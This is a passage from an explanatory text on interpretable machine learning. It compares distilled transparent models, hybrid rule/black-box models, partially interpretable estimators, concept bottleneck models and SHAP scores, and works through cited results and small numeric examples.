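The last figure follows from Ha and colleagues' statement that the model's R² was 10% higher than the network's. The model is a weighted sum of 30 numbers, the six largest coefficients at each of five widths. It runs more than 200 times faster than the network. Biologists could also check the learned pattern, a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, against what they knew about the process.

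The second row is a control reported by Singh and colleagues. Adapting the wavelet to the data without the attributions closed most of the accuracy gap between the simple model and the network, and adding the attributions made the simple model more accurate than the network. This is the most direct evidence that an explanation can help make a transparent model more accurate. But the network was small and had only 2,936 training events, and even the best model left about three quarters of the variation unexplained. A stronger network might have remained more accurate than the simple model.

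The other problem was estimating the density of matter in the universe from simulated mass maps. The transparent model finds peaks in a map, measures how steep they are with four small filters taken from the learned wavelet, and compares the result with typical maps for different densities. Its typical error was 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for the network. Two hand-designed filters, each used in the same procedure, gave errors of 0.0126 and 0.0137.

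The comparison with the network favors the peak-counting procedure. All the maps came from ten simulated universes, and the procedure selects whichever of the ten fits best, while the network could output any number. Astronomers looking at the real sky would not know that the answer was one of ten values. The comparison between filters is more convincing because those models all shared this advantage.

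### How a simpler copy can beat its source

An explanation computed from the training data adds no information to them, so a copy can beat its source only by making better use of the same data. Averaging is one way to do so. Suppose a network predicts a disease risk separately for each year of age, and its errors are random and independent, with variance σ². A copy gives one prediction for a band of k ages, the average of the network's k predictions. This reduces the variance of the error to σ²/k, but the copy ignores real differences in risk within the band. If those differences have variance v, the copy has the lower squared error when

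σ²/k + v < σ²

If the network is typically wrong by 4 points and the band covers 16 ages, this becomes 1 + v < 16. The copy is then more accurate if the real risks in the band typically differ from their average by less than about 3.9 points. If the network is typically wrong by only 1 point, that limit falls to just under 1 point, so a copy is more likely to improve on a poor source than on a good one.

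The calculation also shows which errors a copy keeps. If the network uses a shortcut that raises the predicted risk by 4 points at every age, averaging won't reduce those 4 points. People may find the shortcut more easily in the copy, but distillation won't remove it.

### Extracting features from a black box

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, used a black box to decide how to divide up the features of a logistic regression. For each numerical feature, their software computes a partial dependence profile,

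profile at value x = average over all cases of f(x, the case's other features)

where f is the black box. For age, this means setting everyone's age to 30, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for other ages. The software cuts the feature wherever the profile changes markedly, and merges categories to which the black box responds alike. It then trains a logistic regression on the resulting groups.

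On German credit data, the new model adds 0.58 to an applicant's score for a loan of more than 12 and up to 30 months, and 1.11 for a longer loan. On one split of the data, it had 25 parameters and an AUC of 0.79, while ordinary logistic regression had 49 parameters and an AUC of 0.78. The black box also had an AUC of 0.79.

Results across 30 datasets were more mixed. These are five of them, with tuned boosted trees as the source.

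| Dataset | Ordinary logistic regression | Source | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Eye state from brain waves | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Speech sounds | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Scenes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

To two decimal places, the copy matched this source on eight datasets and never beat it. The copy did better than ordinary logistic regression on nine datasets and worse on 15. Gosiewska and Biecek found no significant difference in AUC between sources and copies, but their test did not pair the scores by dataset, so it could miss a small, consistent loss.

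The published version, *Simpler is better* (2021), claims that developers can "very often" simplify complex models without losing performance. In the preprint, the copy was within 0.01 of the tuned trees on 16 of the 30 datasets. But on 13 of those 16, ordinary logistic regression was also within 0.01 of the trees or ahead of them, so the black box was unnecessary for those datasets.

Copies of another black box, a support vector machine, outperformed the original on seven datasets. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute such cases to the greater variance of flexible models, as in the age example. Ordinary logistic regression did at least as well as the copies on all seven, so the support vector machine was a poor model to copy for these datasets.

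The boosted trees in these tests weren't really opaque either. Each tree made a single split, so together they formed an additive model that developers could have plotted as curves. The method's main weakness is that the software examines one feature at a time and can't pass on combinations of features. The support vector machine, which could combine features, scored 1.00 on an artificial puzzle whose answer depends on such combinations, while its copy scored 0.71. Gosiewska and Biecek propose extracting these combinations in future work.

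### Giving the easy cases to a transparent model

A hybrid model sends each case to one of two models. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, start with a finished black box and search for short rules that can replace it on part of the data. If a case fits a rule, the rule decides. Otherwise the black box does. The search minimises

error + α₁ × (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ × (share of cases the rules decide)

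Raising α₂ makes the rules decide more cases, and raising α₁ keeps the rules short. Wang and Lin use "transparency" to mean the share of cases decided by the rules, but "coverage" is a clearer name. In another version, a linear model decides cases that score above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and the black box decides those in between.

Suppose the rules cover 60% of cases. They are right on 90% of these, where the black box would be right on 91%. The black box is right on 82% of the other cases. Overall accuracy is then

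hybrid: 0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 82 = 86.8%

black box alone: 0.60 × 91 + 0.40 × 82 = 87.4%

The hybrid makes six more mistakes per thousand cases, and 600 of the thousand people get a decision they can read. In general, if c is the coverage, r and b are the accuracies of the rules and the black box on the covered cases, and g is any improvement in the black box on the rest, then

hybrid − black box = c × (r − b) + (1 − c) × g

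If the black box is fixed, g is zero, and the hybrid is more accurate than the black box only if the rules are more accurate on the cases they cover. They can be, because a short rule is less likely to fit chance patterns.

Wang and Lin tested the design on four tables of data. The middle columns show test accuracy.

| Prediction | Best black box | Best short tree or rule model | Hybrid as coverage rises |
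|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 86.2% | 85.0% | Almost no loss up to about half of cases |
| Effects of exposure to violence on young people | 90.4% | 88.6% | Slight gain at about 80%, then a rapid fall |
| Use of a coupon offered to a driver | 77.4% | 67.8% | Steady fall |
| Frisking after a police stop | 70.2% | 67.9% | Steady fall |

One hybrid for the income data uses two rules, with nine conditions in total, to decide 71.6% of cases. Its overall accuracy is 85.0%, compared with 85.6% for the black box it partly replaces. The first rule predicts an income below $50,000 for anyone with no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education, no bachelor's degree and a job outside technical support. The second covers unmarried people and some others aged 41 or under who work less than 40 hours a week and have no capital gains.

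An ordinary decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves also reached 85.0%, and people can read its reasoning in every case. The hybrid is therefore better only for a reader who wants two rules and can't use a tree with more leaves.

Both rules also predict the lower income, so everyone the hybrid classifies as earning more gets that answer from the black box, with no readable reason. The coverage of 71.6% does not show which people get no reason. A lender that used such a model to approve loans could give readable reasons for many refusals, but if the tax authorities used it to select high earners for an audit, the black box would choose all of them.

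A medical example leads to a similar conclusion. Wang and Lin predicted cardiovascular disease over ten years in 12,907 patients, with a random forest (AUC 0.766) as the black box. In some hybrids, the transparent part covered less than half of the patients, and the hybrid still ranked patients less accurately than a linear model with 19 nonzero weights. A user who finds such a linear model readable would not choose those hybrids, but Wang and Lin point out that some users might reject the linear model because they don't want to multiply and add.

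#### Can a hybrid beat the black box?

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, give a theoretical reason to think so. They derived an upper bound on the probability that a hybrid's error exceeds a given level, and found that the bound is tightest at an intermediate coverage. The best coverage rises with the amount of training data, because the black box can then learn from a smaller share of it, and falls as the black box becomes more complex. The argument assumes that some hybrid makes no errors and that developers already know which cases to give to each part. Ferry and colleagues warn against reading practical values from the bound because it is loose.

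They also proposed making g positive by choosing the rules first and then training the black box with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover. With their setting α = 1, a mistake on one of these cases counts about 2.7 times as much in training as one on a covered case, and with α = 2 about 7.4 times. In the invented example, the extra weight would have to raise the black box's accuracy on the uncovered cases by more than 1.5 points to make up for the rules' mistakes.

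The largest improvement Ferry and colleagues report from it is 2.27 points, on employment data. But the rules had to cover at least 95% of cases there, so the gain applied to about one case in twenty and added only about 0.1 points overall. Too much weight could also make the black box overfit when few cases were left for it. Another drawback of training the black box after the rules is that it can't correct them, whereas rules fitted to a finished black box can correct some of its mistakes.

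Ferry and colleagues report that their hybrids performed as well as a black box alone, or better, while remaining partly transparent. Their software also lets developers set a minimum coverage. Earlier methods searched at random and often missed the coverage developers wanted.

#### Adding a correction to every case

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, combine the two models within each prediction:

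f(x) = Σ πⱼ(xⱼ) + κ(x)

Each πⱼ is a readable curve for one feature, and κ is a correction from boosted trees that can combine features. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model predicts an income of $150,000, of which $40,000 comes from a doctorate, $80,000 from a degree in computer science, $20,000 from working in California and $10,000 from the correction. Training penalises large corrections. Wang and colleagues measure how much of the model people can read by dividing the R² of the curves alone by the R² of the whole model.

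The method reportedly competes well with black boxes and beats fully readable models. In a survey of 57 people, it was about as easy to understand as a linear model. But a high average ratio doesn't protect an individual. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who score above 1.5. If someone gets 1.3 from the curves and 0.4 from the correction, the total is 1.7, and the unreadable correction has caused the refusal. Because the software reports the correction separately each time, the bank could find such applicants and have a person review their cases.

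### Making a network predict through concepts

With images, a transparent model needs features that people recognise, and a network can supply them. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one part of the network estimates concepts that people have named, and another predicts the label from those estimates alone. For arthritis in a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Developers can train both parts together by minimising

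label loss + λ × concept loss

which requires training pictures with concept labels as well as the final answer.

Suppose the second part is the sum 3 × (spurs) + 2 × (narrowing), and the network estimates spurs at 0.1 for a patient who clearly has them. A doctor can change the estimate to 1, which raises the score by 2.7. A heatmap doesn't let the doctor make this kind of correction. The network that estimates the concepts is still a black box, so the doctor can check whether it found a spur but not how it found it.

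Information can also leak through the concepts. Suppose two species of bird both have yellow bellies, and the other concepts don't separate them. The network could estimate "yellow belly" at 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other. Both estimates count as correct, but the second part can tell the species apart by checking whether the number is above 0.85. The reader sees a prediction based on a yellow belly, although it depended on something else in the picture.

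Training can produce this leak because it often lowers the total loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the estimate from 0.9 to 0.8 for half of the birds raises the average concept loss by about 0.06. Telling the two species apart instead of guessing can lower the label loss by up to 0.69, so the leak reduces the total loss unless λ is above about 12. The leak also interferes with corrections like the doctor's, because changing both estimates to 1, the true value, makes the model predict the same species for every bird.

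Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 before the second part uses it would stop this leak, but the model would then have to guess between the two species. The lasting solution is to add a concept that distinguishes them. A sharp fall in accuracy after rounding suggests that the model was relying partly on information other than the named concepts.

#### Adding concepts to a finished network

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes a method that does not require labeling every training picture. The method finds a direction for each concept inside a trained network, like the directions Anders and colleagues used to suppress artifacts. It measures how far each picture's activations extend in each direction and trains a sparse linear model on these scores. If the concepts leave out too much, developers can add a correction from the network's full activations.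 The correction may then decide individual cases, which is also a weakness of the estimators of Wang and colleagues.

High accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts in such a model mean what their names suggest. Let a be the network's activations, V the table of concept directions and Va the concept scores. An ordinary linear classifier computes w·a. If there are at least as many independent directions as activations, some list of weights u satisfies

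u·(Va) = w·a

for every picture. With 512 activations, 512 random directions would therefore allow exactly the same accuracy as 512 meaningful ones. Using few concepts limits this effect, and a comparison with the same number of random directions would show how much the concepts themselves contribute.

The sparse-autoencoder classifiers that Kantamneni and colleagues tested in 2025 have a similar design, except that software discovers the features and people name them later. These classifiers did not improve accuracy, whereas SHIFT, in which people removed irrelevant features, did. A readable layer seems to improve accuracy mainly when somebody uses it to correct the model.

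### Explaining a transparent model that is too large to read

An additive model with 46 curves is transparent to a patient researcher but not to a doctor with five minutes. A post-hoc tool can pick out what matters for one patient, and for some models its answer is exact. In a model made only of curves, revealing a feature changes the output by the same amount whichever features came before it, so its SHAP score is

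φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the data

Each measurement's score is the height of the patient's point on that measurement's curve above the curve's average. If a patient's scores add up to 2.1 and the five largest add up to 1.8, a doctor who reads only those five knows that the other 41 add up to 0.3. The curve also shows how the patient's total would change if that one measurement changed. A SHAP score from a black box may not show this, because the effect of one measurement may depend on all the others.

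The result holds only if SHAP fills in hidden features without regard to the known ones, as it usually does. Some versions instead estimate them from the known features. If a model uses temperature in Celsius and ignores a second column in Fahrenheit, such a version gives each column half the credit, even though changing the Fahrenheit column would never affect a prediction.

Maps for pairs of features complicate the scores. In the earlier example of two drugs, the risk is 0 with neither drug, 2 with either one alone and 10 with both. All four groups are the same size, so the average risk is 3.5.

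| Patient | Risk | Score for the first drug | Score for the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both drugs | 10 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Takes only the first | 2 | 1.75 | −3.25 |

The first drug gets 3.25 points in one patient and 1.75 in the other because SHAP divides the drugs' joint effect equally between them, but the scores don't show this.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2023), Bordt and von Luxburg addressed this with n-Shapley values, a family of scores that can report joint effects of up to n features separately. They proved that these scores recover an additive model whose terms each involve at most n features, and that ordinary Shapley values recover one made only of single-feature curves. For the patient who takes both drugs, the version for pairs gives 2.5 points to each drug and 1.5 to the combination. For the other patient, it gives 2.5 for taking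 the first drug, −2.5 for not taking the second and −1.5 for the combination. The first drug now has the same score for both patients, and the joint effect has its own score.

Shapley values describe a model completely only if the model is additive. If a black box combines features three at a time, fully describing how it uses 46 features could take 46 scores for single features, 1,035 for pairs and 15,180 for triples, which is too many for a person to read.

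Software can give the same kind of help with large decision trees by printing the path that led to one prediction and dropping redundant questions, such as whether a patient is over 40 when a later question establishes that she is over 60. The shortened path is still exact, but it explains only one patient's prediction, so an auditor looking for faults still has to examine the whole model.

### When each combination beats both pure choices

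These conditions follow from the mechanisms and the experiments.

| Combination | Better than the black box alone when | Better than an ordinary transparent model when |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent model built from explanations | The source's errors are mostly random, or the copy is nearly as accurate and people will inspect it | The source found a pattern that the simple model missed but can express |
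| Hybrid that divides the cases | The rules are about as accurate on many cases, and the right people get the readable decisions | No readable model handles the remaining cases well |
| Concept bottleneck | People will check and correct the concepts | The raw inputs mean little to people, as with pixels |
| Post-hoc tools on a large transparent model | The large model is about as accurate as the black box | A model small enough to read whole would lose too much accuracy |

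Hidden faults can tip the balance too. Suppose the rules in the invented hybrid could also decide the remaining 40% of cases, but with only 75% accuracy, which would give 84.0% overall. As in the previous section, each model has a hidden fault that costs 3 points, and inspection finds it 70% of the time in readable parts and 30% of the time in a black box. If the fault is equally likely to affect any case, inspection finds it in the hybrid 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 30 = 54% of the time. The expected accuracies in use are

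black box: 87.4 − 0.70 × 3 = 85.3%

hybrid: 86.8 − 0.46 × 3 = 85.4%

rules alone: 84.0 − 0.30 × 3 = 83.1%

The hybrid does slightly better than the black box and much better than the rules, but its lead is fragile. A larger transparent model that scored more than about 86.3% on the test data would beat it. If the fault lay entirely in the cases left to the black box, inspection would find it only 30% of the time. The hybrid's expected accuracy would then fall to 84.7%, and the black box alone would be the better choice.
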